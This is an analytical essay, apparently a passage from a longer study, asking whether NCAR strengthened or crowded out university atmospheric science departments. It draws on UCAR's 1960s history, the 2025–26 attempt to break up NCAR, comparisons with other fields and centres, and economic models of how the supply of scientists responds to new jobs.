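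New York University is harder to judge. Bernhard Haurwitz represented it in 1958, but Ben Davidson held its seat on UCAR's council in 1964. Hallgren's history mentions Haurwitz again in 1967, as a member of the committee to find a new director for NCAR, but doesn't name his employer. James Miller was then the university's only representative in UCAR, although it was entitled to two. The vacancy might be a sign that the department was declining, or the university might just have been slow to fill the seat. Faculty lists for 1958 and 1970 would be much better evidence.

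The one surviving complaint came from Florida State. Werner Baum, who had chaired UCAR's site committee, had left Florida State by January 1964, and he too went to another university, one that did not then belong to UCAR. Hess stayed. In 1968 Florida State led a large field experiment in Barbados, with flights from NCAR's aviation facility and support from its field observing group. Few departments could have paid for that equipment themselves, so Florida State seems to have received something substantial in return for whatever it lost in 1961.

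The departures of Byers and Baum show why a department's loss can be a poor measure of crowding out. A professor who moves between universities weakens one department and strengthens another, but the academic base stays the same size. A historian who looked only at Chicago or Florida State might blame NCAR for departures that had nothing to do with it.

### Colorado's universities

The University of Colorado formally had more to lose than any other university because it gave up its sponsorship of the High Altitude Observatory. Its president told the observatory's trustees that the regents regretted the loss but thought the gain to the state would be greater. UCAR's trustees wanted to end the observatory's special relationship with Colorado so that NCAR would not favor one university over the others. After 1 July 1964, scientists with joint posts had to hold their appointments from either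 the university or NCAR.

The university lost less than this suggests. It still owned the observatory's building, which had opened on its campus in 1960. The observatory's staff stayed there after NCAR's main laboratory opened in 1966, because budget cuts had made the new laboratory too small for them. NCAR also leased space from the university in the building that housed the university's new IBM computer, and NCAR and the university later ran summer colloquia together. The observatory was no longer part of the university, but the university's students and professors were still close to one of the largest groups of atmospheric scientists in the country.

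Other Colorado universities also benefited. Colorado State received the first proposed affiliate professorship and worked with NCAR on hail research from 1968. By April 1966 UCAR had admitted nine new members, three of them in Colorado: the University of Colorado, Colorado State and the University of Denver. Membership required a doctoral program or a clear commitment to one, so NCAR did not necessarily create these universities' programs, but having NCAR nearby probably made them easier to build.

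Whether this hurt other universities depends on the benefit. A student in Boulder can attend an NCAR lecture without taking anything from a professor from Wisconsin, but an affiliate who spends a semester at Colorado State cannot spend it at another university. Hallgren does not give the number of affiliates at each university, so it is unclear whether Colorado got more than its share.

Colorado's location advantage also depended on where UCAR chose to put NCAR. In 1959 UCAR's site committee recommended areas in New York State, North Carolina, the Ohio Valley and a region that included eastern Colorado. Roberts wanted to stay in Boulder, and the trustees then looked only at sites nearby. If they had chosen New York, Cornell might have had the easy access to NCAR that the University of Colorado enjoyed, and might have grown faster.

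Distance did not prevent strong departments from developing elsewhere. Albany and Michigan are both more than a thousand miles from Boulder.

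## What university scientists have said, and how far they rely on NCAR

In the 1960s, universities outside UCAR pressed to join it, and the university scientists who reviewed NCAR complained about what it worked on, not that it existed. When the Trump administration tried to break up NCAR in 2025–26, scientific societies objected immediately.

This testimony mostly favors NCAR, but it came largely from people who helped run NCAR, worked with it or used its equipment. The testimony also can't show whether NCAR strengthened university departments, because a department may rely heavily on a center that has held it back.

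### The universities outside UCAR

At first each member university had two seats on UCAR's board, and other universities had no say in how UCAR ran NCAR. In December 1961 UCAR's executive committee called for a study of how UCAR admitted members. Hallgren reports that the study committee, chaired by George Benton of Johns Hopkins, counted 20 to 25 institutions with an interest in atmospheric science. By October 1962 about ten universities wanted to join, partly because they thought membership was prestigious.

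Benton's committee told the board it could either freeze the membership and make clear that NCAR's facilities were open to every university, or admit every university that met certain academic standards. Houghton feared that universities with only a rotating seat would stop feeling responsible for NCAR. Other trustees thought outsiders would no longer feel they had to join once they understood what UCAR did. Earl Droessler, by then NSF's representative at the meetings, said a broader membership would make UCAR easier to support.

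Some trustees had reservations about meeting the outsiders, but Benton's committee met scientists from Minnesota, Utah, Colorado State and Nevada. It reported in April 1963 that feelings about UCAR's structure were too strong for further delay. Hallgren doesn't record what the four scientists said, or whether any of them complained about losing staff or grants to NCAR.

The board responded by creating a Council of Members, with one representative from each member university. The existing trustees kept control of management. To join, a university had to have awarded two doctorates in atmospheric science in the previous three years, though the board soon relaxed this rule for universities with a clear commitment to the field. Colorado State and Utah joined in October 1964 and Minnesota in April 1965. By April 1966 UCAR had 23 members.

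Some university scientists were still unhappy. A committee appointed in January 1966 to redesign UCAR's management had to address the concern that UCAR asked universities for support without giving them a regular part in its decisions. In May 1967 a board of fifteen took over, with twelve seats for people from member universities, all on the same terms.

The demand for membership shows that universities took NCAR seriously, but not that it was good for them. A department would want a seat whether it found NCAR useful and hoped to get more from it or feared NCAR and hoped to restrain it. Joining cost only a moderate annual fee to cover travel to meetings. Since NCAR was going to exist anyway, even a university that disliked it had little reason to stay out.

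In 1963 UCAR set up a committee on financial support for the atmospheric sciences, which sent questionnaires to about eighty people in the field and received 51 replies. These might have provided more direct testimony, but Hallgren doesn't give the results. Roberts, NCAR's director, chaired the committee, so professors who thought NCAR was taking their grant money would have had to tell him.

### The first reviews

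The Council of Members first met in October 1964, with one scientist from each of fifteen universities. Its duties included reviewing NCAR and representing universities' interests. UCAR had advised each university to send someone other than its scientific trustee, so the reviewers were at least not also managing NCAR.

The council's evaluation committee had six members, from Washington, Arizona, Cornell, MIT, Johns Hopkins and Chicago. Its acting chairman, Robert Fleagle of the University of Washington, had attended the February 1958 meeting that formed the University Committee. As members of UCAR, these men had an interest in NCAR's success, but they also competed with it for staff and money.

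In March 1965 the committee proposed reviewing NCAR's research much as NSF reviewed university research. Each year, scientists in a third of NCAR's programs would write full proposals justifying their work, and NSF would send these to anonymous reviewers. Professors already had to do this to get a grant, so the procedure would have put the two groups on more equal terms. It was probably less demanding for NCAR's scientists, though. A professor whose proposal failed got no money, while the NCAR reviews went to the evaluation committee, which could only make recommendations. Hallgren doesn't mention any program that lost its funding because of a bad review.

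The committee's March 1966 report caused an argument. The committee said that NCAR's central objective should be "major research achievements on the crucial scientific problems" of the atmosphere, and that the main job of its facilities division was to support NCAR's own scientists, so a professor who wanted to use an NCAR aircraft would presumably have had lower priority.

Roberts and several council members objected that this departed from the original plan, under which NCAR was to improve atmospheric research as a whole and respond to the universities' needs. The committee replied that NCAR would help universities most by setting high standards and working with their scientists on joint programs. It also said NCAR had been slow to develop programs too big for a single university.

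That last complaint is the most relevant to crowding out. The planners had justified NCAR by promising that it would take on problems no department could handle alone. But at the end of 1962 the fourteen programs of its Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences followed the interests of individual scientists, which sounds a lot like a university department. If NCAR was doing work a department could have done, it was competing with departments for problems as well as people.

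The committee's solution was a stronger NCAR. In March 1958, the planners had discussed whether the institute should be a facilities laboratory or a think tank, and whether it could be both. Fleagle's committee leaned toward the think tank. This is a little surprising, because one might expect professors who were worried about their departments to ask for a service laboratory with good aircraft and few scientists of its own. The committee's members may have been more interested in having excellent colleagues in Boulder than in protecting their departments, or they may not have thought their departments needed protection.

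The council accepted the report, and the board passed it to its own committees and NCAR's staff. Later reviewers paid more attention to outside users. In 1968 they recommended that NCAR's Facilities Laboratory develop measurement systems only when scientists asked for them. In 1969 they called its operations excellent but criticized its long-range planning and said that it was not effectively using its advisory panels, which included many university scientists.

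UCAR's trustees also tried to limit competition for grants. In April 1963 they decided that NCAR should seek funds from other federal agencies worth no more than about 10 percent of its NSF budget. Roberts wanted NCAR to depend on NSF alone, partly because it would then compete less with universities for separate research grants. The board agreed in April 1964, with an exception for special projects. The policy evidently did not last, since Trenberth later had to apply to other agencies.

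The National Academies' 2007 review found fairly steady grant success rates, which is favorable to NCAR. But the review dealt with how NSF should support atmospheric science from then on, and steady success rates don't show whether departments would have been stronger if NSF had never built NCAR.

### How universities came to share the equipment

NCAR originally planned its computer for its own staff. In April 1962 a report to UCAR's executive committee recommended buying a Control Data 6600, one of the fastest machines then planned, for $6.75 million. NSF repeatedly removed the computer from NCAR's budget proposals.

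In the fall of 1963 a subcommittee of the President's Science Advisory Committee, chaired by the statistician John Tukey, considered the request. It concluded that NCAR, which did not yet have enough expertise of its own, could justify the machine only if outsiders used it too. NCAR then leased a smaller computer and set up a facility to share with universities. Control Data finished installing a leased 6600 in May 1966, and NCAR bought it a year later.

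Outside users therefore helped NCAR make its case for a large computer, and in return they got access to a machine that few departments could have afforded. But this arrangement also made it easier for NSF to turn down a department that wanted a large computer of its own.

NCAR asked outside scientists what they needed before it built its aircraft facility. It began a survey with the Weather Bureau in the fall of 1962, then set up a group chaired by Robert Ragotzkie of the University of Wisconsin. Early in 1964 the group recommended that NCAR establish a national aircraft facility. NCAR was to start with aircraft for its own staff and then expand to meet a significant part of the universities' needs.

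University scientists did not always want NCAR to be in charge. In March 1964, another group, chaired by Hans Panofsky of Penn State, recommended building a facility for studying small-scale weather but did not say what NCAR's role should be.

NCAR's balloon station in Texas launched 83 flights in its first full year, 68 of them for science. By September 1965 NCAR's field support group was helping several universities and had little capacity to spare. Universities had begun to rely on NCAR within five years of its opening, largely because their scientists had asked for things they could not buy themselves.

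### The attempt to break up NCAR

In December 2025 a senior White House official told USA Today that the administration wanted to eliminate NCAR's climate-related work and move some of its functions elsewhere. UCAR had not heard of the plan before then, according to Physics Today. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, called NCAR "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country". Only about 100 of NCAR's roughly 800 employees work in its climate division.

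NSF said it would concentrate NCAR's modeling and forecasting on subjects such as weather prediction, severe storms and space weather. It also said it would look for new managers for the supercomputer, two research aircraft and the Mesa Laboratory, NCAR's best-known building. In January 2026 it sent scientists a letter asking for their views on the restructuring, with a deadline of 13 March.

In February, before all the replies had arrived, NSF decided to transfer the NCAR-Wyoming Supercomputing Center, which NCAR had run since 2012, to another operator. Pampuro reports in *Judge keeps control of supercomputer with Colorado climate lab* that the new operator was to be the University of Wyoming. UCAR sued on 16 March.

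On 1 June Judge R. Brooke Jackson issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the transfer. The government's lawyers had argued that NSF was still planning the transfer, but Jackson found that NSF had already made a final decision, had given no adequate reason for it, and had never expressed dissatisfaction with UCAR's management. NSF admitted that it had not "duly considered" the responses to its January letter, according to CBS News.

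UCAR had argued that the transfer was part of a campaign to punish Colorado for its voting policies and for imprisoning Tina Peters, a former county clerk. Jackson wrote that NSF's decision would be arbitrary if political or personal animus had played any part in it. Colorado Politics' *Judge blocks federal retaliation against Boulder climate agency* (2026) describes the ruling as finding that the transfer probably broke federal law and may have been retaliation.

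The injunction was narrower than some headlines suggested. It kept the supercomputer under NCAR's management while UCAR's case continued, but the rest of the plan was still a threat. *Environmental group sues over plan to shutter NCAR* (Heltzell, 2026) reported that an environmental group brought a second federal lawsuit in August to stop the administration from closing NCAR. *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center* (Kusnetz, 2026) reported that the group called the move "politically motivated".

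UCAR was still managing NCAR on 21 October, under an interim president, Eric Barron (Merket, 2026, *UCAR and NSF NCAR researchers honored by AMS and AGU*). According to an online petition, *Demand Transparency from UCAR on the Dismissal of NCAR Director* (2026), UCAR forced out NCAR's director, Everette Joseph, whose last day was 13 November. The petition's supporters are critics of that decision, so it is weak evidence about why he left.

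### Who objected, and why

The American Meteorological Society and thirteen other scientific societies wrote to the White House and Congress to express concern. The societies represented fields including astronomy, physics, geology, entomology and microbiology, so the objections came from well beyond meteorology departments. A campaign led by the American Geophysical Union had produced 37,000 emails and phone calls to Congress by February 2026.

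When the plan to break up NCAR became public, scientists called the center the field's "beating heart" and its "glue and the oil", according to Physics Today. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at the University of California, said a breakup would greatly diminish NCAR because it was "more than the sum of its parts". Several researchers feared losing a large research center that universities direct.

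Most of the people the magazine interviewed had ties to NCAR. Swain is also a research partner there, and others had worked for NCAR or UCAR or had collaborated with the center. Clifford Jacobs, a former NSF program director, told the magazine that everybody feels they have "ownership in NCAR". These people know NCAR well, but the magazine was less likely to have interviewed a professor who had given up applying to use the center's aircraft or had lost a good colleague to it.

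UCAR had the most direct interest, since it would lose control of a facility it managed. Its lawsuit reportedly relied on constitutional limits, NSF's procedures and claims of political retaliation. None of these grounds required UCAR to show that NCAR had strengthened university departments.

Physics Today quotes nobody who wanted to redistribute NCAR's money or equipment. The University of Wyoming clearly stood to gain, since it would have taken over the supercomputer. That would have made Wyoming more important without necessarily giving other universities anything.

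NSF proposed to narrow NCAR's work and find new managers for its equipment, but not to close the laboratory and give its budget to departments as grants. Even a professor who believed that NCAR had crowded out university research, and who would have supported such grants, had good reason to oppose this plan. The protests are therefore weak evidence of what university scientists would choose if they were offered the money.

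It is also unclear how much university research suffered. UCAR reported losing several specialists, including eight from the laboratory that runs NCAR's computing, after NSF announced its plans for the supercomputer. Jackson expected the losses to continue without an injunction. *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center* (Waldman, 2026) reported a warning that the damage might already have been done. According to the November petition, NCAR's aircraft are "shuttered" and its employees have lived with deep uncertainty.

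These are effects on NCAR. Measuring the effects on departments would require knowing how many field projects professors canceled, how many computing jobs failed or waited longer, and how many students had to change their theses. The computer stayed with NCAR, so the episode did not fully test what universities would do without it. Even the transfer would have been a limited test, because NSF proposed to change the computer's operator, not switch it off.

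### What the records of use show

Records of NCAR use help check the testimony because they include people whom reporters did not interview. They support the claim that many institutions use NCAR, but are much weaker evidence of how much each depends on it.

| Measure | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers served in a year, apparently by the computing center | 3,752 | Pampuro |
| Universities and other institutions using the computing center | more than 575 | Colorado Politics |
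| Visitors to NCAR in fiscal year 2025 | more than 600, from 165 institutions | Physics Today |
| Registered users of NCAR's Weather Research and Forecasting Model | 39,000 worldwide | Physics Today |

The figure of 575 comes from court documents and includes institutions that are not universities. At least the last two figures come from UCAR, which has an interest in showing that universities need NCAR, though that is no reason to think the numbers are false. Another figure, of about 1,500 users at more than 500 universities, is only 40 percent of Pampuro's total. It may cover a different period or use a narrower definition of a user.

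UCAR has 129 members, so at least 446 of the institutions that use the computer do not belong to it. This is good evidence that NCAR serves people outside the consortium, the main thing nonmembers might have doubted in 1963.

The atmospheric science departments' use of the computer is harder to work out. AIP counted 42 American universities that had recently awarded doctorates in the field. If all of them use the computer and the 3,752 researchers are spread evenly across 575 institutions, those 42 universities have about 274 users, or 7 percent. If each of the other 533 institutions has only one user, the 42 universities have about 3,200, or 86 percent. The published totals are consistent with both figures. The number of users in each department would be far more useful.

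The visitor count has a similar problem, because it doesn't include how long people stayed. To fill the 54 posts the planners set aside for them, 600 visitors would have to stay nearly five weeks each on average. If they averaged one week, they would fill fewer than 12 posts. Some probably came for a meeting and went home the next day, which can be worthwhile but isn't what the planners had in mind.

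The 39,000 model users include people around the world, and some who registered years ago may not have run the model since. Reliance on software is also less immediate than reliance on an aircraft or a computer. If NCAR closed, a professor could keep running a copy of the model, though it would gradually become outdated without maintenance. A professor who needed an NCAR aircraft for a field experiment next month would have a problem immediately.

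The number of people who use NCAR does not measure how much they depend on it, because some have better alternatives than others. The Department of Energy has faster supercomputers, and some of NCAR's users could presumably get time on them or on a university machine. Others might find that their research did not fit the department's mission, or that moving their models took months.

### Relying on a center that did harm

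Even perfect records of how departments use NCAR would measure what they would lose if it closed now, not what they have gained because NSF built it in 1960.

As before, A(t) is the size of the academic base with NCAR, and A₀(t) is the size it would have had if NCAR had never existed. Let C(t) be its size if NCAR had operated for decades and then closed. The loss from closing NCAR is A(t) − C(t), while the benefit of having built it is A(t) − A₀(t). These are equal only if closing NCAR would put departments in the position they would have been in without it, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Without NCAR, some departments would have spent sixty years buying computers, hiring programmers and training people to build models, and they can't do all of that in the year after a closure.

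Three invented departments show how different the two answers can be. The numbers are professors.

| Department | With NCAR | If NCAR had never existed | Soon after NCAR closes | Loss from closing | Benefit of having built it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs NCAR's climate model | 10 | 13 | 7 | 3 | −3 |
| Flies on NCAR's aircraft | 10 | 6 | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| Hired two former NCAR fellows | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 | +2 |

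The first two departments would protest equally loudly if the government tried to close NCAR, and both would be right about what they stood to lose. But without NCAR, the first department would have developed its own modeling group and would have three more professors. The third department could lose NCAR without much trouble, even though NCAR once helped it. Someone who measured benefit by asking who would suffer from a closure would wrongly conclude that NCAR had strengthened the first department and had not helped the third.

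Some departments may depend on NCAR's climate models partly because NCAR replaced modeling groups the departments would otherwise have built, as in the first row. NCAR's aircraft fit the second row better, because few departments were likely to buy and operate their own. NCAR's postdoctoral program might have produced cases like the third row.

A break-up could still provide some evidence about crowding out if researchers followed university departments for ten or fifteen years. They would record how much each department used NCAR beforehand, then compare heavy users with light users. If the heavy users shrank at first, that would show they had depended on NCAR. If they later grew beyond their old size, and NCAR's budget had gone into university grants, that would suggest NCAR had been holding them back. If the government had cut that money instead, a lasting decline might only reflect the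 lost funding.

Fleagle and several of the other 1960s reviewers had worked in university meteorology before NCAR opened, so they could compare the field before and after. The scientists who defended NCAR in 2026 know what it would be like to lose it, but very few of them can have been professors before 1960, when departments had to manage without it.

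## Other fields, other countries and other research centers

We can't observe how atmospheric science would have developed in the 1960s without NCAR, but we can compare it with other sciences that were organized differently in that decade. American oceanography grew around several institutions and had no single national laboratory. Astronomy gained a national observatory, Kitt Peak in Arizona, in 1958. Kitt Peak is NCAR's closest American counterpart because NSF paid for it and a consortium of universities ran it.

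In the 1970s, doctorates grew faster in oceanography than in atmospheric science. They barely grew in astronomy, which, like atmospheric science, had a national center. Something other than a national center must explain much of the difference between these fields, so the comparison with oceanography is weak evidence against NCAR.

### Doctorates in three fields

The counts from 1966 onward come from two National Science Foundation tables, *Ocean sciences degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient* and *Astronomy degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient*, and from the atmospheric series already described.

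| Doctorates | Atmospheric science | Oceanography | Astronomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | about 10 | at least 5 | 22 |
| 1966 | 34 | 39 | 66 |
| 1970 | 55 | 66 | 111 |
| 1975 | 45 | 86 | 131 |
| 1980 | 90 | 110 | 121 |

The 1959 row is only a rough guide, because it combines three kinds of count. The oceanography figure covers only the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Scripps's *Ph. D. Degrees Conferred by Departments of Oceanography and Marine Biology* lists six names for 1958, five for 1959 and four for 1960. The astronomy figure comes from AIP's breakdown of physics doctorates by specialty, which may not match NSF's definition.

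The number of oceanography doctorates would have grown almost eightfold from 1959 to 1966 if Scripps had been the only source in 1959, but at about the same rate as in atmospheric science if other universities awarded another six or seven that year. Astronomy doctorates tripled over the same period, but AIP counted only ten in 1960, and from that year they increased more than sixfold. We can therefore learn little from these fields about the years when NCAR was hiring its first scientists.

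The later figures are better. The next table uses three-year averages and adds the earth sciences, mostly geology, from the National Science Foundation's *Earth sciences degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient*. The last earth science figure is NSF's total for the whole group minus the other two fields.

| Average doctorates a year | Atmospheric science | Oceanography | Astronomy | Earth sciences |
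|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–68 | 40 | 45 | 76 | 332 |
| 1969–71 | 54 | 54 | 112 | 402 |
| 1979–81 | 83 | 111 | 115 | 375 |
| Change, 1969–71 to 1979–81 | +54% | +106% | +3% | −7% |

If atmospheric science had grown at oceanography's rate in the 1970s, universities would have awarded about 111 doctorates a year in the field around 1980, or 28 more than they did. At astronomy's rate, they would have awarded about 55, or 28 fewer. Astronomy had a national center, as atmospheric science did, but oceanography did not. Since an equally large difference arose between the two fields that both had national centers, the shortfall against oceanography is poor evidence that NCAR did harm.

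The choice of years matters a little. Between 1968–72 and 1978–82, five-year averages grew 36 percent in atmospheric science, 105 percent in oceanography and 4 percent in astronomy. Oceanography's lead is larger with these averages and is unlikely to be due to chance.

Oceanography's lead had nearly disappeared by 2004–06, when universities awarded an average of 143 doctorates a year in oceanography and 139 in atmospheric science. The two fields had also been level around 1970. Over the whole period from 1966 to 2006, universities awarded 27 percent more doctorates in oceanography (4,839) than in atmospheric science (3,819), but a comparison of only the first and last years would miss most of that difference.

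### Why oceanography is not a clean comparison

A comparison field should have had the same changes in funding as atmospheric science, apart from NCAR. Oceanography had its own boom. *Building a New Foundation for the Ocean Sciences* (2007), a history of NSF's early support for the field, describes that support as extremely limited until the late 1950s. After Sputnik, the federal government spent more freely, and the National Academy of Sciences' Committee on Oceanography lobbied for a share. Another Academy committee made a similar case for meteorology in the same years.

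Federal funding for oceanography continued after that. Congress created the Sea Grant program for university marine research in 1966, and NSF ran its part of the International Decade of Ocean Exploration through the 1970s. NSF's atmospheric budget, by contrast, was flat after inflation. The two fields would come out level in the 1970s if ocean funding raised oceanography's doctorates by just 34 percent more than atmospheric funding raised meteorology's, which is easy to believe.

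Oceanography also had research centers. The Office of Naval Research had allowed Scripps and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts to broaden their work, according to the National Research Council's *50 Years of Ocean Discovery* (2000). By 1950 the office was also supporting the University of Washington, whose program had more or less stopped during the war. The comparison is therefore between a field with one large center and a field with several, some of them inside universities.

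The origin of Woods Hole resembles the one described in the Blue Book. A committee of the Academy, chaired by the biologist Frank Lillie, recommended it after observing that American oceanographers had to teach themselves the basics of their subject. A contributor to the National Research Council's volume complains that Lillie then ignored this problem and concentrated on a research facility. A small resident staff worked there with visiting scientists and the visitors' students, who learned as apprentices. In 1968 Woods Hole started a joint doctoral program with MIT. NCAR has never awarded degrees, so the two laboratories may have affected the number of doctorates quite differently even if they had similar effects on research.

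Scripps, which is part of the University of California, trained people who went to work for its competitors. Its records list positions, apparently held by its graduates, at Oregon State, Texas A&M and the Hawaii Institute of Geophysics, and in government. A center inside a university can train replacements for some of the professors it attracts, which is harder for a laboratory without its own students.

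The degree counts may also overstate oceanography's growth in the 1970s, because some students who would once have taken a geology degree may have taken one in oceanography instead. Until the 1980s, most ocean scientists had trained in another discipline, such as chemistry or geology, as the National Research Council's contributor notes. The National Academies likewise decided that they could not define a research oceanographer as someone with a doctorate in ocean science. Between 1969–71 and 1979–81, the annual number of earth science doctorates fell by about 27, while the number in oceanography rose by 57. If all 27 had moved to oceanography programs, relabeling would explain almost half of oceanography's growth.

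### Kitt Peak and the astronomers without telescopes

Astronomy shows more clearly what a national center can do for universities that own little equipment. The National Academy of Sciences' 1964 panel report, *The Present Position in Ground-Based Astronomy*, judged only two of the country's telescopes adequate for the hardest problems, the 200-inch at Palomar and the 120-inch at Lick, both in California. Each could keep about 10 to 15 staff astronomers busy. Their observatories were not federally supported and generally did not let outsiders use their instruments.

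The managers of the private telescopes turned down good proposals from other universities month after month. The panel worried about "top-notch men who, by accident, are not among the fortunate staff members". Kitt Peak would have the only large telescope outside this private system, and it would have to serve more than 700 potential observers. The panel thought a major project needed at least 15 nights a year, or it would take three or four years. At that rate, one telescope with clear skies all year could serve about 24 projects, so the panel concluded that a single new instrument would not be enough.

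Without Kitt Peak, an astronomer at a university that had no large telescope would often have had no access to one. NCAR's research aircraft are more like Kitt Peak in this respect than its computer models are.

Astronomy doctorates grew quickly in the 1960s and then stopped growing. One review pointed out that the surge only brought astronomy into line with the average 7 percent annual growth of other sciences. A later National Academies astronomy panel, working at the end of the 1970s, reported that universities had awarded about 150 doctorates a year that decade for work in astronomy, roughly 50 of them through physics departments. NSF's figures average 127 for the decade, so they probably leave out some of these doctorates. Physics doctorates fell by a third after 1970, so astronomy, like atmospheric science, did better than the field closest to it.

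Both fields with a national center beat their neighbors in the 1970s, but this is weak evidence in favor of such centers. Space telescopes and radio astronomy were producing new subjects, which gave astronomers a reason to stay in school that had nothing to do with Kitt Peak. Oceanography, which had no national center, beat its neighbor, geology, by an even wider margin.

The panel's survey also shows that a field can have plenty of doctorates but a weak academic base. The panel followed the careers of 165 postdoctoral researchers for two years, after which only 15 percent had a tenured or tenure-track job. Most were still in astronomy but in temporary positions. The share of American Astronomical Society members working in education fell from 64 to 58 percent between 1973 and 1978, while the share at observatories and research institutions rose from 8 to 13 percent. The panel did not consider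 these shifts significant, because the samples were small and the description of one category had changed. Growth of research centers at the expense of faculties would produce shifts in this direction, but the panel had a simpler explanation, that universities were not creating enough posts.

### Britain's distributed center

Britain's National Centre for Atmospheric Science dates from 2002. The Natural Environment Research Council funds it each year, and its budget is about £30 million. Its headquarters are in Leeds, but its staff of more than 200 work at twelve universities and research institutes. They study climate, air pollution and severe weather, and they provide other scientists with instruments, computer models and data storage. The center also ran a research aircraft until 2026.

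This arrangement addresses one of the complaints against NCAR. When the British center hires someone from a university department, that person can keep the same office, attend the same seminars and perhaps supervise the same students. The department keeps the person, though it may lose some teaching because the center pays for research and services. Some of the chemists whom NCAR's planners consulted in 1958 wanted something similar, but at a single host university.

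Spreading a center's groups across universities doesn't remove the competition for people altogether. If the center recruits a scientist from a university without a group, that university loses as much as it would have if the scientist had moved to Boulder. Universities also still compete with the center for money if the research council's budget is fixed. Large equipment still has to be kept somewhere. A research aircraft, for example, can't be divided among twelve campuses, so its operator needs a national booking system whether or not the scientists work in one place.

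No published evaluation seems to isolate the center's effect on its host departments. A simple comparison of hosts with other universities would overstate the center's benefit, because a funder naturally places staff where atmospheric science is already strong. A better study would follow the hosts from well before 2002 and compare them with departments of similar size and growth rate at the time. It would also count the losses at universities the center hired from. Otherwise, a scientist's move from one British university to a group at another would look like growth.

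### A synchrotron and its runner-up

Economists deal with the missing counterfactual by looking for research centers whose hosts were chosen almost by accident. *My Precious! The Location and Diffusion of Scientific Research* (Helmers and Overman, 2017) uses this approach to study the Diamond Light Source, a £380 million synchrotron that opened in Oxfordshire in 2007. A synchrotron produces very bright X-rays, which scientists use to examine proteins and materials.

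The government had seriously considered another site, near Manchester. Helmers and Overman used research around that site to estimate what would have happened around Oxfordshire without Diamond. They tracked related research through scientific papers and patents and found that Diamond created a highly localized cluster of such work. This is evidence of crowding in, at least for scientists who live nearby.

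The comparison between Oxfordshire and the Manchester area is weaker evidence for Britain as a whole. If a group that writes ten papers a year moves from Manchester to Oxford to be near the machine, the gap between the two widens by twenty papers a year, although Britain produces as much research as before. The site near Manchester also had an older synchrotron, which closed in 2008, so part of the gap may come from what Manchester lost rather than what Oxfordshire gained.

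The equivalent for NCAR would be to compare universities near Boulder with universities near the other areas that UCAR's site committee recommended. But Roberts's wish to stay in Boulder made the choice of site less random, and faster growth at the University of Colorado might reflect the strengths that had attracted him rather than NCAR's influence.

### What happens when scientists are scarce

A facility study measures where research takes place. Other economists have asked whether more spending produces any more research when the number of people who can do it is limited.

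Most research spending goes to salaries. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee argued that the number of scientists responds slowly to pay, so a good part of any new federal money goes into higher salaries for existing scientists. He used the Current Population Survey, a large household survey of jobs and earnings, to compare the pay of scientists and engineers as federal research spending rose and fell. Pay rose significantly with spending, especially in occupations close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

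For example, if an agency increases its research budget by 10 percent and salaries rise by 3 percent as a result, the amount of research rises by only about 7 percent. Treating the 10 percent as extra research overstates the true increase by more than 40 percent.

Goolsbee's result matters for departments because everyone who employs scientists has to pay the higher salaries, including those who got none of the new money. A university that wants to keep its cloud physicist has to match the new rate, and so can afford fewer people. But his data cover very large groups, such as all physicists, and federal spending across the whole economy. A single laboratory with about 100 scientists would have a much smaller effect on pay, except in a field as small as meteorology was in 1960.

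In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the opposite situation, the sudden arrival of many scientists. After 1992 many Soviet mathematicians moved abroad, a large group of them to the United States. They were strong in some branches of mathematics and rare in others. Borjas and Doran used records of publications, citations and employers to compare American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the Soviets' with those whose research did not.

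The mathematicians who faced competition from the émigrés published less and were less likely to write a very highly cited paper. More of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' work roughly made up for the lost output, so Borjas and Doran found no sign that American mathematics as a whole had grown much. One possible explanation is that the number of good university posts, and perhaps the space in journals, did not increase enough for the new arrivals.

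Training more doctorates may not be enough to protect departments. If universities have a fixed number of posts, training twice as many people produces more applicants without adding professors. However, the comparison cannot show every benefit of the émigrés' arrival. If their ideas helped mathematicians in all branches equally, both groups would have gained and the gap between them would have stayed the same.

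Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) comes closest to the trade-off NCAR offered departments, which lost some people and gained the use of equipment. Waldinger studied German and Austrian science departments, which lost widely differing shares of their scientists to Nazi dismissals and of their buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted for decades. Losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced output by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect soon disappeared. The loss of outstanding scientists did the most harm.

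On those numbers, a department would lose by trading professors for access to aircraft. I would not push the analogy very far, and neither would most historians, because a dictatorship that persecutes its scientists also makes it hard to hire good replacements, while American universities in the 1960s had growing budgets. German departments could also rebuild an ordinary laboratory, whereas few American departments could have bought a research aircraft. Still, Waldinger's result adds to doubts about the Blue Book's replacement argument.

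### How supply elasticity works

The supply elasticity of scientists is the percentage by which their number rises when their pay or prospects improve by one percent. If it is zero, better jobs bring no additional people into the field. If it is two, a 5 percent improvement brings in 10 percent more.

Take a field of 300 scientists, half of them at universities, and let a new center hire 30. Write ε for the supply elasticity and η for the percentage by which other employers cut their scientific staff when pay rises by one percent. If x is the rise in pay, as a fraction, the number of scientists must equal the number of jobs:

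300(1 + εx) = 300(1 − ηx) + 30

This gives x = 30 / [300(ε + η)]. Other employers then lose 30 × η/(ε + η) scientists. The table uses an assumed value of 1 for η.

| Supply elasticity | Rise in pay | New scientists | Lost by other employers | Lost by universities, at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| 1 | 5% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 20 | 10 | 5 |

With a fixed supply of scientists, every scientist at the center is missing from somewhere else. As supply becomes more elastic, the loss shrinks but never becomes a gain. Departments can gain only if the center does something besides hiring, such as attract students who would not have come for the pay, help departments win grants or lend them equipment.

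If the number of scientists doubled over the following six years, the departments' position would look much better. How much of that improvement the center caused would depend on why the number doubled.

| After six years | All scientists | At the center | Everywhere else | Everywhere else without the center | Center's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
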